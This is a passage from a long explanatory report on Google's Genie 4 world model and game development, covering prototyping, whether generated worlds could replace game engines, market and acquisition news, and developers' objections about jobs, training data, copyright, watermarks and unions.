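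When that happens, though, the fault is in the code, where the designer or the agent can find and fix it. If water passes through a closed door in Genie 4, the designer can only type another instruction or start again. A coding agent is therefore the better choice for any question about rules, even if its first attempt is poor.

Genie 4 has the advantage over a coding agent when the designer wants to know how a place feels. An agent's first version of the station may well have flat blue water and capsule-shaped passengers, which would be too crude to frighten anyone. The agent could narrow the gap by adding ready-made models, lighting and recorded sound, but each addition takes time and the designer has to know what to ask for. Genie 4 adds details such as wet coats and flickering lamps without the designer having to specify them.

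Kowatek's *Google's Genie 2 "world model" reveal leaves more questions than answers* includes a sharper objection, which the podcaster Ryan Zhao made after Google announced Genie 2. Zhao argued that if a team needs a prototype to answer "what if there was a space", its design process has already gone wrong. This seems right for puzzle and fighting games, where the space serves the rules and the rules should come first. It is less convincing for horror and exploration games, where the place can be most of the idea. Genie 4 also lets designers add events and sound to the space, so a prototype can now test a more specific question, such as "what if the lights went out while the water was rising".

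The designer of the station might spend a morning with Genie 4 finding a mood and an afternoon with a coding agent working out a rough set of rules. The two tools may also merge. If Google turns the "hybrid world models" that Tejas Kulkarni described at the launch briefing into a product for designers, code could track the water level while the model generates realistic water.

### What game creatives need

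Before Genie 4 existed, Microsoft interviewed people who do creative work in game development to learn what they needed. The interviews, reported in *World and Human Action Models towards gameplay ideation* (Kanervisto, Bignell and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), were semi-structured, meaning that the interviewers prepared topics but could follow up on whatever came up. The researchers used the findings to decide what their own model should do and how to evaluate it.

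They concluded that creative work depends on two habits that existing AI models supported badly. One is divergent thinking, or coming up with many different ideas before choosing one. The other is iterative tweaking, in which a designer makes a small change, looks at the result and adjusts it again.

From these needs, Kanervisto and colleagues derived three capabilities that a model should have. It should generate consistent gameplay, so that a scene continues sensibly. It should generate diverse gameplay, so that one starting point can lead to several continuations. And it should preserve the user's changes, so that if a designer adds an enemy to a scene, the enemy is still there in later frames.

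The researchers and the game studio Ninja Theory built a model called Muse to meet these needs. Muse can generate a game's visuals, a player's controller actions, or both. A designer could therefore let it play a scene forward and see what a typical player might do there, whereas Genie 4 responds to a person at the controls. According to Microsoft's page about Muse, the researchers trained it on a single game, Ninja Theory's *Bleeding Edge*. This makes it a poor fit for the flooding station, because a game that doesn't exist yet has no recorded play to learn from, while Genie 4 needs only a description.

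The study is the best evidence here of what developers want from a world model, and it doesn't depend on Google. But Microsoft was also building a product of this kind, and interviews about developers' needs can't show that a model meeting those needs leads to better games.

By these standards, Genie 4 should be good for divergent thinking. The designer can ask for a Victorian station, a concrete one from the 1970s and one made entirely of stained glass (Google's own prompts include a stained-glass landscape), and walk through all three in a morning. Building three stations from blocks would take longer, and they would look much the same.

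Tweaking is harder, because a text edit can also change things the designer wanted to keep. A designer who likes the concrete station and only wants the lamps lower may also get a slightly different staircase.

A reference image helps with this. One of Google's prompts specifies an image as the exact first frame, so the designer could start every session from the same picture of the station and change one phrase of the description each time. The opening views would then be close enough to compare. Everything outside that first picture, including the far platform and whatever is down the stairs, could still differ between sessions.

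## Whether generated worlds will replace game engines

Developers who use a generated world as a prototype still need an engine to build the game. The bolder view is that world models will eventually replace the engine too. Players would then explore the generated world itself, and nobody would have to build the game first.

### What each version of Genie added

The case for replacement rests mostly on how quickly the gaps have closed. Jack Parker-Holder recounted the history in *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds*, an August 2025 interview in a16z speedrun, a newsletter from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In 2022 the team wanted to train AI agents in simulated worlds but didn't have a wide enough variety of them, so it decided to train a model to generate them. That model became the first Genie.

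Parker-Holder called Genie 2 "a bet that autoregressive generation could scale". It generated 3D worlds and could simulate smoke, mirrors, gravity and water, but its worlds typically degraded after 20 seconds. The team then partnered with Shlomi Fruchter, who had worked on GameNGen, the DOOM model, and Genie 3 ran in real time.

In May 2026, heise online listed moving people, ambient sound and 4K resolution as still out of reach. Parker-Holder said the team had "pretty good ideas for the next few steps". Five months later, Genie 4 had sound and a crowded railway platform, but still no 4K. Runway, known for AI video tools, also released a world model with interaction and generated audio, GWM Worlds 2, a few months before Genie 4, according to 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026). Parker-Holder also told heise online that "compared to LLMs, we are in 2021", the year before ChatGPT came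 out. If that comparison holds, it is hard to predict the limits of world models in 2031 from today's.

虎嗅网 describes a user's test of Genie 4 in which a mouse in a suit appears at a Victorian tea table. The user types that a porcupine walks past and that the mouse grows wings and flies. The mouse then grows wings, takes off and lands on a coffee cup.

To make these changes in an engine, an artist would model the wings and attach them to the mouse's skeleton, an animator would make them flap, and a programmer would code how the mouse flies and lands on a cup. Engines handle rendering, animation, physics and audio in largely separate systems, and engineers mostly improve them one at a time. A world model learns all four from recordings, so a better network or more footage can improve them together. Genie 4 can also show maple seeds spinning to the ground and silk moving in the wind, for which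 an engine programmer would probably use two different methods.

The mouse clip also has a flaw that a game designer would notice. The user asked for one porcupine, but a row of them walked behind the cup.

That points to a weakness in the argument from progress. Most of what Genie has gained since 2024 is something a user can see or hear. An engine also keeps track of facts behind the picture, such as how many porcupines there are, and Google has not said that any version of Genie does this. The trend is a good reason to expect models to get better at drawing, animation and sound, but a much weaker reason to expect them to handle a game's rules.

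### Who expects engines to disappear

People who speak under their own names tend not to claim that generated worlds will fully replace game engines. According to the a16z newsletter, startups such as World Labs create richer simulations than "traditional methods like game engines" allow. A studio could agree with that and still want an engine to run the game. A footnote in the newsletter discloses that Andreessen Horowitz has invested in World Labs. Parker-Holder's team thinks mainly about robotics and simulating disasters, according to heise online.

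虎嗅网 imagines people roaming an open game of their own design, in which any choice or idea could trigger the next part of the plot. Video Games Chronicle's *Numerous video game company share prices dropped following Google’s Project Genie* mentions unnamed "pro-AI enthusiasts" who suggested that later versions could reduce the need for game developers.

Andrew Marok, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, rejected the view that generated worlds will replace game engines. He wrote in February that investors seemed to have jumped from "world models can generate environments" to "therefore engines are obsolete". Sherwood News' *Video game experts say Google’s Project Genie isn’t an industry killer* (2026) quotes his note in its account of how game companies' shares had just moved.

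### Share prices after Project Genie and after Genie 4

Google opened Project Genie on 29 January 2026, and video game stocks fell the next day. Kachwala (2026) reported the afternoon's falls for Reuters in *Videogame stocks slide on Google’s AI model*, and Peters gave the closing figures in *Video Game Stocks Fall After Google Announces AI World-Generation Tool*.

| Company | Main business | Fall by the afternoon of 30 January | Fall at the close |
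|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | Game engine and advertising | 21% | 24.22% |
| Roblox | Platform for games that users make | Over 12% | 13.17% |
| Take-Two | Publisher of *Grand Theft Auto* | 10% | 7.93% |

Unity's shares fell as much as 28 percent or so during the day, from the previous day's close of $38.40 to $27.80. Video Games Chronicle reports a 35 percent drop, but that doesn't match the prices it lists. Shares in CD Projekt and Nintendo also fell.

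Unity's fall makes sense if investors thought generated worlds would replace engines. The reason for Take-Two's fall is less obvious, because a publisher might save money if worlds became cheap to make. Sherwood News explains that investors also expected Take-Two to compete with many more games, some of them copying famous ones.

The app gave investors little reason for alarm. Piotr Poniatowski, an analyst at mBank, noted that users couldn't crouch, climb, dodge or shoot in its worlds, and called it a "one-minute-long walking simulator generator". Dylan Becker of the investment bank William Blair described the concerns about games as "overblown". At the time, shares in one industry after another were falling whenever someone announced an AI product for it. The January share prices are good evidence of investors' fears, but not of the model's abilities.

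Genie 4 is much more capable, yet no similar sell-off seems to have followed it. Roblox shares fell in after-hours trading on 29 October, two days after the announcement, but Takahashi (2026) ties that drop to the company's quarterly results in *Roblox grows revenues in Q3 by 16%, but stock falls*. Unity's shares jumped 22.8 percent on 5 November (StockStory, *Unity (NYSE:U) reports upbeat Q3 2026, stock jumps 22.8%*, 2026).

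Take-Two's stock fell almost 4 percent on 19 November, the day Google opened Genie 4 to developers and *Grand Theft Auto VI* came out. In *Take-Two Stock Just Sank Almost 4% on the Day GTA VI Launched*, Phillips (2026) points to a market that fell about 2 percent and to hedge funds that had bet the stock would drop once the news was out.

Unity's jump doesn't show confidence in engines, though, because the company had just reported its first quarterly profit since it went public, and most of its revenue comes from advertising. According to Mobilegamer.biz's *Unity posts first profit since its IPO as Vector grows 126%* (2026), advertising brought in $457 million of the quarter's $622 million in revenue. The division that includes the engine brought in $165 million, about 27 percent, and grew 8 percent over the year.

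That growth shows that developers aren't abandoning Unity yet. But Unity would probably be growing at this stage even if generated worlds were eventually going to replace game engines, because a studio halfway through a three-year project is unlikely to give up its engine because of a new model.

### The AMD and Amazon deals

In the autumn of 2026, AMD and Amazon agreed to spend billions of dollars on startups that make world models. The companies' stated reasons have little to do with games, though the deals can look like a bet against game engines.

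AMD, which makes graphics and AI chips, announced on 28 September that it would buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in shares. Fei-Fei Li, the AI researcher who co-founded World Labs, will become AMD's chief scientist. *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the companies expect to close the deal by the end of the year if regulators approve. The technology could help power robots and self-driving cars, and the purchase should help AMD design chips for them and compete with Nvidia. *AMD Acquires World Labs* (gen-ai.news, 2026) highlights Atlas, a World Labs model that generates and simulates 3D environments and whose uses include robotics.

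In October the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon was in talks to buy Decart for around $7 billion, but the deal turned out to be narrower than early reports suggested. Decart makes Lucy, a model for editing live video, and Oasis, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon in talks to buy AI start-up Decart for around US$7 billion* (2026). The original 2024 version of Oasis imitated Minecraft.

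On 23 November Amazon announced an agreement to buy Decart's optimisation software, which makes AI models run faster and more cheaply on different chips, and to hire the founders and their team. Amazon's stated aim is to make AI systems faster and cheaper, according to Xinhua's *Amazon buys Israeli startup Decart AI's tech for estimated 7.5 bln USD* (2026). Amazon did not disclose the price. Dina (2026), in *Amazon buys Decart’s AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn*, attributes the figure to an unnamed source cited by Bloomberg and notes that regulators still have to clear the deal.

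Deutscher (2026) confirms in *Amazon acquires key assets of AI startup Decart for reported $7.5B* that the purchase excludes the world models Lucy 2.5 and Oasis 3. Deutscher also notes that Oasis 3 is meant to generate training data for robots, which is very different from generating a game like Minecraft.

虎嗅网 mentions another purchase, in which the electric-car maker Rivian bought the world-model startup Third Dimension to help develop self-driving cars. The buyers therefore seem to want simulated roads and warehouses, or a way to run AI models for less. Cheaper models would also help generated games, but only as a side effect.

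### The engine makers' answer

Engine makers have mostly argued that a picture of a world is only part of a game. Zhang Junbo, the chief executive of Unity China, made this case before Genie 4 came out. As 刘 reports, Zhang doesn't really believe that one sentence can generate a game, but does expect AI to change a production line that has relied on dozens of kinds of specialist. The engine would then act as a central dispatcher, connecting the user with models, assets, code and the release process.

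In the flooded railway station, one model might make the benches, a coding agent might write the rules for the water, and another model might record the announcements. Something still has to combine these into a program that runs on a player's console and that the team can patch a year later. Zhang reasons that AI models mostly produce assets and worlds to experience, while a game also needs rules, balanced numbers and logic for its interactions, and the studio has to keep changing and running it for years.

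Matthew Bromberg, Unity's chief executive, made a similar argument on an earnings call on 11 February, less than two weeks after the company's share price fell. He predicted that world models would be "a source of inspiration and assets for creators" and would not replace engines, according to Sherwood News. "They are complementary, not duplicative," he told investors.

On the same call, Bromberg promised a new version of Unity's AI tools that would let developers "prompt full casual games into existence". That sounds like the one-sentence game that Zhang doubts. The two positions are compatible if the prompt produces a Unity project, with code and objects that a developer can open and correct. Casual games, such as simple phone puzzles, also tend to need fewer rules than a large role-playing game. Still, Unity thinks more of a game can come from a prompt than Zhang's remark suggests.

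Roblox responded in early February by opening a public test of a "4D" creation tool, which generates working objects, such as a drivable car with moving wheels.

Marok, writing about Take-Two, gives the most detailed defence of large publishers. In Marok's view, Take-Two's value depends less on being able to create a game than on being able to ship it to a huge audience, which takes cinematic quality, deterministic gameplay, live services and multiplayer modes that make money. Joost van Dreunen, who runs the games analytics firm Aldora, likewise argued that lasting value comes from companies' own engines, live operations and player communities, all of which take years to build.

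Unity and Roblox would probably say their tools still matter whether or not it was true. Their statements also came before Genie 4, so they don't address a model that generates sound and follows a plan. The point about multiplayer is harder to dismiss. If two players stand in front of the same door, it has to be locked for both of them or neither. Two separately generated video streams can easily show it locked for one player and unlocked for the other, unless something outside both streams records its state.

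Google's own actions partly support the engine makers. It announced a partnership with Unity on 7 October 2026, three weeks before announcing Genie 4. *Unity Climbs 4% as Google Partnership Opens Game Creation to Non-Coders* (Moadel, 2026) reports that Google's experimental Playground lets adults make playable games from text prompts without writing code. The companies planned a more advanced version, Unity Spark, for later in the year. Spark uses the Unity runtime, the part of the engine that runs a finished game on the player's device, and would add professional-level game mechanics and detailed 3D graphics.

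When Google wanted to offer people more advanced games, it went to an engine company, even though it had Genie. This suggests that Google doesn't yet regard Genie as a substitute for an engine. It doesn't rule out generated worlds replacing engines, since Google may be pursuing both approaches, and a product for 2026 has to use technology that works by then.

Investors again treated the companies differently. Unity rose 4 percent to $46.57 that morning, well above its price before the January fall, while Roblox dropped 4 percent. Moadel attributes the difference to Roblox owning both the tools for making games and the platform where people play them, so a free builder from Google competes with its main business. The threat to Roblox in October therefore came from a tool closely tied to an engine.

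### Models that make 3D files for an engine

Bromberg's mention of assets suggests a compromise in which an AI model makes the scenery and an engine runs the game. 刘 reports that people in the industry expect studios to import world models' output into engines as material. This is misleading for Genie 4, because the imported material would be a recording of the flooded station, which a game character couldn't move through.

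A persistent 3D asset is a stored model or scene file that an engine can load, edit and reuse. Most contain meshes, which describe surfaces as thousands of small triangles with exact positions and images wrapped around them. A newer format, the Gaussian splat, describes a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs. Splats can look very realistic, but they don't form a solid floor, so developers usually have to add an invisible mesh for characters to stand on.

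World Labs has taken this route with Marble, its system for making 3D environments from text. Pulse 2.0's *World Labs Raises $1 Billion To Advance Spatial Intelligence* calls Marble the company's first product and lists investors including Autodesk, whose software many game artists use to build models, and Sea, which owns the games company Garena. The venture arm of the chipmaker AMD says in *Investing in World Labs* that each of the startup's products moves it closer to "interactive 3D creation and simulation".

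In simplified notation, the middle route has one step for the AI model and two for the engine:

$$A = G(c), \qquad s_t = U(s_{t-1}, a_t), \qquad x_t = R(s_t, A)$$

The model $G$ turns the description $c$ into a file $A$ and then stops running. On each tick, the engine's rules $U$ calculate the new game state $s_t$ from the old state and the player's action $a_t$. The drawing code $R$ then makes the picture $x_t$ from the new state and the file. With Genie 4, by contrast, the model has to run for as long as the user plays.

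Suppose the designer of the flooded station makes it both ways.

| | Genie 4 | Persistent 3D asset in an engine |
|---|---|---|
| Walking away from a bench and coming back | The model has to draw the bench again | The bench is still in the file |
| Moving the bench ten centimetres | The designer can ask, but can't set the distance | The designer changes one number |
| Typing "the lights fail" during play | The model tries to show it at once | It works only if somebody has programmed it |
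| Rising water and frightened passengers | They can come with the scene | The team has to add them |
| Sound | It comes with the picture | The team has to add it |
| Releasing the game | Every player needs access to the running model | The file ships with the game |

A generated 3D asset lacks most of what makes Genie 4 exciting. A new 3D station is usually empty, with no passengers and no flood, and its doors may not work. If the file treats a wall as one continuous surface, the ticket-office door is part of that surface until somebody cuts it out and adds a hinge. With its drivable car, Roblox is trying to close this gap by generating an object's behaviour along with its shape.

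Genie 4 does not produce a file of the world that several people could work on for months, as they might when building a location in a game engine. A team could try to recover 3D shapes from a Genie 4 recording, as surveyors do from overlapping photographs of a building. But that method requires the scene to keep the same shape in every image, so any drift in the recording would damage the result.

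For a studio that wants to release a game soon, the asset is the more useful output. It saves some of the work of building scenery and fits into the team's existing tools, and the engine still runs the gameplay.

### Where the two sides disagree

Part of the dispute is about what counts as an engine. Matrix-Game 4.0 combines ordinary code with a video model, and Google's talk of "hybrid world models" suggests a similar approach. Someone who expects models to replace engines could say that the model in such a system has taken over rendering and animation, which account for much of an engine's code. An engine maker could answer that the engine is the code that stores the state and applies the rules, which the system still uses.

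Marok thinks games will always need that code, and says that the reasons released games rely on determinism are "structural, not cosmetic". On this view, better pictures don't bring a world model closer to being an engine. Supporters of replacement can reply that Genie 3's consistency emerged from training, and that reliable rules may emerge the same way.

Progress so far doesn't settle whether generated worlds will replace game engines. Duration rose sixfold in just under two years, from Genie 2's 20 seconds to the two minutes that press reports give for Genie 4. A 40-hour game is 1,200 times longer still, and at the same rate of growth Genie would reach that length in about seven and a half years. This estimate is very rough, since the 20-second and two-minute figures may not measure the same thing. Even a model that kept the station looking right for 40 hours could still get the number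 of sandbags wrong.

The sides also have different games in mind. 虎嗅网 imagines a game that belongs to one person and changes with every whim, so it may not need rules that anyone else could check. If millions of people came to enjoy such worlds, engines could lose a large part of their audience even if no model could ever do an engine's work. Van Dreunen and Marok are thinking of games that large communities share for years. When a player in one of those games sells a sword to a stranger, the game has to record the new owner, and today it does so in the stored game state.

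## Why many developers and players object

Some developers would refuse to use Genie 4 even if it had longer sessions, sharper pictures and every capability of a game engine. They object to generative AI's effect on jobs, how companies train it, what it imitates and its use in place of a designer's own choices.

By early December 2026, no named studio, developer or union appears to have published a substantial response to Genie 4. The day after the launch, 刘 quoted an unnamed person in the industry who found the pace of progress hard to believe, and an internet user who joked that game studios were in a long meeting that day. The objections below concern generative AI in general, or Project Genie when it still ran on Genie 3. Most seem to apply to Genie 4 as well, but the people who made them haven't said so.

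### What developers told the surveys

The best evidence of opinion is *2026 State of the Game Industry*, a survey published in January 2026 by the organisers of the Game Developers Conference (GDC). It covered more than 2,300 people who work in games and has a margin of error of 3 percentage points. Just over half the respondents live in the United States, and GDC acknowledges that the sample doesn't represent the industry worldwide.

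In a GDC survey, 36 percent of respondents said they use generative AI tools as part of their job. GDC also asked what impact they thought generative AI was having on the game industry.

| Survey year | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 21% | 18% |
| 2025 | 13% | 30% |
| 2026 | 7% | 52% |

Another 30 percent called the impact mixed in 2026, down from 51 percent a year earlier. GDC warns that changes to the survey, such as including more marketers, investors and support staff, make comparisons between years difficult. But people on the business side tend to be friendlier to AI, so including more of them should have made the 2026 result less negative. The rise in hostility is therefore probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

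Opinions differ by role. Among visual and technical artists, 64 percent called generative AI's impact negative, as did 63 percent of designers and writers and 59 percent of programmers. Executives were more likely than average to call it positive, but only 19 percent did. Among business professionals, 58 percent use the tools, far more than in most other groups, yet they are less hostile. This doesn't really support GDC's comment that people in games seem to like generative AI less the more they know about it. A simpler explanation for the differences is that people dislike a tool more when it does the work they trained for.

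Only 35 percent of the respondents who used AI, or about one in eight of all respondents, said they used it for prototyping. Those who use AI don't necessarily approve of it. An artist in Ukraine told GDC, "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired."

The survey asked about generative AI as a whole, and respondents who used AI named ChatGPT most often, so the results may not apply to generated worlds. An artist who objects to image generators might object either less or more to a generated railway station that a player can walk through for a minute.

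Later evidence is thinner. NewMaxx (2026), in *Major industry survey finds that, surprise surprise, 9/10 game devs think generative*, relayed a March report that nine in ten developers want fuller disclosure of AI use on Steam, the largest store for PC games, but gave no sample size or question wording. In June, Wood (2026), in *Why so many game developers don't want to use generative AI*, collected the views of more than 30 developers, whose credits include *Dispatch*, *Dragon Age* and *Marvel Rivals*. These interviews help explain why developers object but can't establish how common the objections are.

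### Jobs, and first jobs in particular

Yarn Spinner, a company that makes software for writing game dialogue, refuses to use AI or add it to its products. In a post on hey.paris, one of the people behind the company summarises its reason: AI companies make "tools to either fire people or demand more work without hiring anyone new".

Game workers have grounds to worry about their jobs. In GDC's survey, 28 percent of respondents had lost a job in the past two years, and almost half of those had not found another. Three-quarters of the students surveyed were concerned about their prospects, though the sample of about 50 was too small for the exact share to mean much. Students mentioned a lack of entry-level jobs, competition from experienced people who had been laid off, and displacement by AI.

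Using Genie 4 for prototyping could remove work that trains junior artists. They often start with simple props, temporary textures and rough versions of rooms, and learn how the team works by having someone senior correct them. If a designer can use Genie 4 to see a flooded station in a morning, the studio may not need a junior artist to make a rough version. The senior artist who builds the final station still has a job, but the studio will need a new senior artist in ten years, and fewer junior artists may have been trained to take over.

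The best reply is that AI has so far been a minor cause of the layoffs. When GDC asked people affected by the layoffs what reasons their employers had given, only 6 percent mentioned automation or AI, compared with 43 percent for restructuring and 38 percent each for budget cuts and market conditions. Small teams may also be unable to make a game at all without AI. A solo developer in Germany argued that using AI was acceptable for anything too big for one person and a few freelancers, adding that "it is worse to NOT make the game."

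This reply is stronger for layoffs than for hiring. Counts of lost jobs don't include vacancies that studios never advertise, and employers choose which reasons to give. Some respondents also blamed AI indirectly, because investors were moving money from games to AI companies. Nobody has good figures yet on how many junior posts have disappeared for this reason.

Other developers think refusal won't last, at least in large companies. PC Gamer's *AI in big budget games is inevitable, say dev vets* quotes veterans of *Assassin's Creed* and *EverQuest 2* who accept that developers hate AI but expect that "the money is still going to drive absolutely everybody to do it". This prediction is about budgets and doesn't answer the objection that the tools are harmful.

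### Training on other people's games

Data sourcing was among the most common complaints in the written answers to GDC's survey. About 30 percent of more than 1,600 answers opposed using AI tools in any capacity. (GDC used an AI tool of its own to sort them.)

A world model has to learn from recordings, and games are convenient because the picture responds to a player. The first Genie learned from gameplay videos on the internet. For Genie 2, Google disclosed only that it used a "large-scale video dataset", according to Silicon Republic's *Google claims AI model Genie 2 can generate interactive worlds* (2024). In January, Google told The Verge that Project Genie was "trained primarily on publicly available data from the web", according to Nintendo Life's *Google's 'Project Genie' Is Basically A Massive Plagiarism Tool* (2026).

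Anyone can watch a "publicly available" video, but that doesn't mean its owner agreed to its use in training an AI model. Gameplay footage usually involves at least two owners, the person who recorded and perhaps narrated the video and the studio that made everything visible in it. Many studios allow players to post such videos because they help sell the game, but a studio that allowed this in 2017 wasn't agreeing to help train a product that might compete with it.

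Defenders of training can answer that designers also learn by playing other people's games, and that copyright protects a particular game rather than the idea of jumping on platforms. They also have some legal support in the United States, where two federal judges in California ruled in June 2025 that training language models on books could be fair use, which requires no permission. Neither case involved game footage, and both judges left room for different results on other facts.

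The comparison with a human designer is reasonable for general skills, such as knowing how a camera should follow a running character. It fits less well when a model reproduces something specific, as happened soon after Project Genie opened.

### The worlds that looked like Nintendo games

Jay Peters of The Verge tested Project Genie around its launch in January and got playable imitations of *Super Mario 64* and *The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild*. According to Kotaku, the player could move and jump, and could also glide in the Zelda world. Other users posted worlds in the style of *Grand Theft Auto* and Harry Potter, according to Creative Bloq's *Can Google's Project Genie really 'make Mario and Zelda games'*, and WN Hub also lists Shadow the Hedgehog.

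Peters was surprised when Link, the hero of the Zelda games, jumped and opened a paraglider. Peters guessed that the model had been trained on many videos of *Breath of the Wild* players jumping and then gliding, and so predicted that a glide would come next. If so, the model copied part of how the game plays as well as Link's clothes.

Project Genie had some protection against this. Peters also tried to recreate *Kingdom Hearts*, a series that mixes Disney characters with original ones, and the app refused when he typed the characters' names. But Nintendo Wire reports that a more basic description without the names produced a near-perfect likeness. A filter that checks only the prompt can easily miss such a likeness. To catch it, Google would also have to check the generated frames, and in a live world it would have to check them continuously.

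Shortly before Peters published his article, the app stopped making Mario worlds, citing the "interests of third-party content providers". According to IGN, Google DeepMind product manager Diego Rivas called Project Genie a research prototype "designed to follow prompts a user provides" and said Google was monitoring closely and listening to feedback. Google's launch post, which Rivas wrote with colleagues, listed weaknesses in realism, control and length but didn't mention copyright. ScreenHub's *Google’s Project Genie AI game creation tool is already sparking copyright takedowns* noted that Google had not set out specific rules on infringing output.

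Rivas's statement puts the responsibility on the user, which is fair when somebody asks for Mario but less fair for the paraglider, which the model added on its own. Kotaku went too far in saying that the imitations weren't legal and that Project Genie "knows" this, since Google may have blocked Mario just to avoid a dispute, and no court has ruled on these worlds.

A studio mostly has to worry about resemblances it doesn't notice. Developers often build test levels out of existing games, and they could argue that this is a normal part of prototyping and that a private copy that never leaves the studio does little harm. But suppose a designer asks Genie for a cheerful hero on a floating island and likes the result. The designer could ask a human artist what they had been looking at, but Genie provides no such history. If the hero resembles one from another game, someone on the team has to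 recognise it before it ends up in their own.

### Genie 4's filters and watermark

Google has not published details of Genie 4's training data or said which filters the model uses, so it is unclear whether the trick that worked for *Kingdom Hearts* still works.

The closest thing to a clue about Genie 4's protections is Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, which describes a version of the video model that Genie 4 reportedly builds on. It mentions "advanced production filters" and says Google has restricted edits that change what people say in a video until it better understands the risks. Genie 4 might share some of these protections, but it also generates speech as part of a live scene, so Google can't simply reuse its rules for editing finished clips.

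Google is clearer about SynthID, the invisible watermark in everything Genie 4 produces. Anyone can upload a video to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI made it. According to Google, Gemini checks the picture and the sound and can identify which segments contain the watermark. A publisher could use this to check whether a trailer included a recording from Genie 4.

The hidden watermark, SynthID, matters more now that the visible one is optional. In August 2026, Google began letting Gemini users turn off the visible label on images, videos and music. Gizchina's *Google Finally Lets You Remove Gemini's Visible AI Watermark* (2026) reports that the files still carry SynthID and C2PA data, a standard record of where a file came from.

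A positive SynthID result shows that Google's AI made or edited something, but a negative result is weaker evidence, because another company's model may have made the video or someone may have damaged the watermark. When Google added video checks to the Gemini app, Briefly's *Google's Gemini app can check videos to see if they were made* noted that nobody yet knew how easy SynthID would be to remove or whether other platforms would detect it. If an artist repaints a still from Genie 4 by hand, the watermark may not survive, even though the composition came from the model.

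SynthID also can't show what a model learned from or whether its output copies somebody's work. Starling Lab's *World Model News* (2026) describes uploading one of Dorothea Lange's 1930s photographs of migrant workers to Project Genie and walking around inside it. When the writer turned around, the model had invented a dusty landscape that matched the photograph. A watermark on the recording would identify all of it as AI output, without separating the shack in Lange's photograph from the invented landscape behind it.

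### Who makes the design choices

Some developers object to generative AI even if it eliminates no jobs and copies nothing. For them, making a game consists largely of making small choices, and a generator makes most of those choices for them. One GDC respondent, who owns a studio in Norway, saw no need for tools that make assets "because creating the game is what gives us joy".

For the flooded station, the designer asked for brown water, frightened passengers and a footbridge. Genie 4 has to fill in everything else, including how far apart the benches are, which door is open, how old the passengers look and where the light falls. Most of these details will follow whatever was common in its training videos. In a level made of grey blocks, somebody put the open door there, and a colleague can ask them why.

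Developers who dislike the results often call them generic. TechYes' *Gdc 2026 ai game developer conference* (2026) quotes Abby Howard of Black Tabby Games, the studio behind *Slay the Princess*, who thinks generative AI "makes it feel cheap". Adam Saltsman of the independent studio Finji answered "Absolutely not" when asked whether he would consider using it. Better models could weaken Howard's complaint, which is partly about quality, but they wouldn't resolve the complaint about choices, because a more convincing station contains even more details that nobody on the team chose.

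Developers accept some default choices with every game tool, though. An engine comes with standard lighting and physics, and many games use trees bought from an online shop. Choosing one station out of five generated ones is also a design decision, much as a film director chooses a location without building the street. And because a team can't load a Genie 4 world into an engine, it has to rebuild the station by hand and can reconsider every bench and door as it does so.

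The team may not actually reconsider them. Tim Bender runs the strategy-game publisher Hooded Horse, whose contracts ban AI assets. The company also advises developers not to use generative AI anywhere in the process. In an interview that Griffiths quotes, Bender explained that somebody might put in a generated picture as a placeholder and then forget to replace it. Recordings from Genie 4 are harder to leave in a game by accident than pictures are, but a team that has looked at the same generated station for a month may rebuild it bench by bench because everyone is used to it.

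Some developers accept AI only for material that players never experience. An audio director in New York told GDC that nothing their studio generates with AI reaches players. Others judge the tools task by task. Gamepressure's *Generative AI is overhyped nonsense and we don't need it* reports that AI does reasonably well at 2D graphics, temporary assets and voices for games that don't need high-level acting. But Scott Goffman of Panic Ensues Software tried generating 3D models as a starting point and found that fixing them would take longer than making them from scratch.

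Players may decide how much AI studios use, though they can only react to uses they know about. GameRant's *Gamers and Devs Are Pushing Back Against AI in Game Development* cites the reactions to *Arc Raiders*, a shooter with some AI-generated dialogue, and to AI use by Larian, the studio behind *Baldur's Gate 3*. An interviewee named Brown expects studios to back away if customers reject games that are obviously AI-made, and to use more AI if customers like the results.

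### What a studio has to disclose and what it owns

Steam has required developers to disclose AI-generated content since January 2024. Two years later Valve, which runs the store, reworded the disclosure form to focus on what players see or hear, such as a game's art, sound, writing and store page. The form doesn't cover tools that only make development more efficient. If an AI model generates content while the game is running, developers must also describe the safeguards that stop it from producing anything illegal.

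Copyright raises a separate problem, because in the United States it protects only work with a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025. Two months earlier, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone generally don't give a person enough control over the output to count as its author. A person can still own the copyright in the parts they made, such as a painting that remains recognisable in the result, or a creative arrangement of generated pieces.

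The table shows how both sets of rules might apply to the flooded station. Neither Valve nor the Copyright Office wrote its rules with Genie 4 in mind, so some of the answers are uncertain.

| Use of Genie 4 | Disclosure on Steam | Copyright in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| A private session to test the mood | Probably none | Little protection for the recording |
| A station that artists build themselves after seeing a session | Probably none, if no generated material remains | Normal protection for what the artists made |
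| A clip in the game's trailer on Steam | Yes | Others may be free to reuse the clip |
| A released game that generates its world live | Yes, with a description of the safeguards | Weak for the generated scenes, normal for code that people wrote |

Besides writing a prompt, someone exploring a Genie 4 world steers the camera for a minute or two, and camera work can be creative. US courts don't appear to have decided whether that would make the user an author of the recording. A studio that owns no copyright in the recording could still infringe someone else's rights by publishing it. If the hero looks too much like Link, for example, Nintendo may be able to object.

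SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, struck against major game companies for almost a year, largely over AI, and its members approved a new agreement in July 2025. Companies that signed it need a performer's informed consent to make a digital replica of the performer's voice or likeness, and performers can suspend that consent during a strike. This protects actors whose voices a studio wants to copy, but it does less for actors who aren't hired because Genie 4 can generate a character's voice without copying any particular person's.

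Unionised workers at ZeniMax, a group of studios owned by Microsoft, agreed terms in 2023 that require the company to tell the union when AI may affect their work and to negotiate if the union asks. A clause like this could apply to a tool such as Genie 4 because it depends on how AI affects people's work, not on whose voice or face a model copies.

Few people in the game industry have such protection. In GDC's survey, 82 percent of American respondents supported unions for game workers, but only 10 percent of all respondents belonged to an industry-wide union and 2 percent to one at their company. Most of the rest can refuse to use a tool like Genie 4 only if their employer's policy allows it.

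## Whether a generated world stays the same

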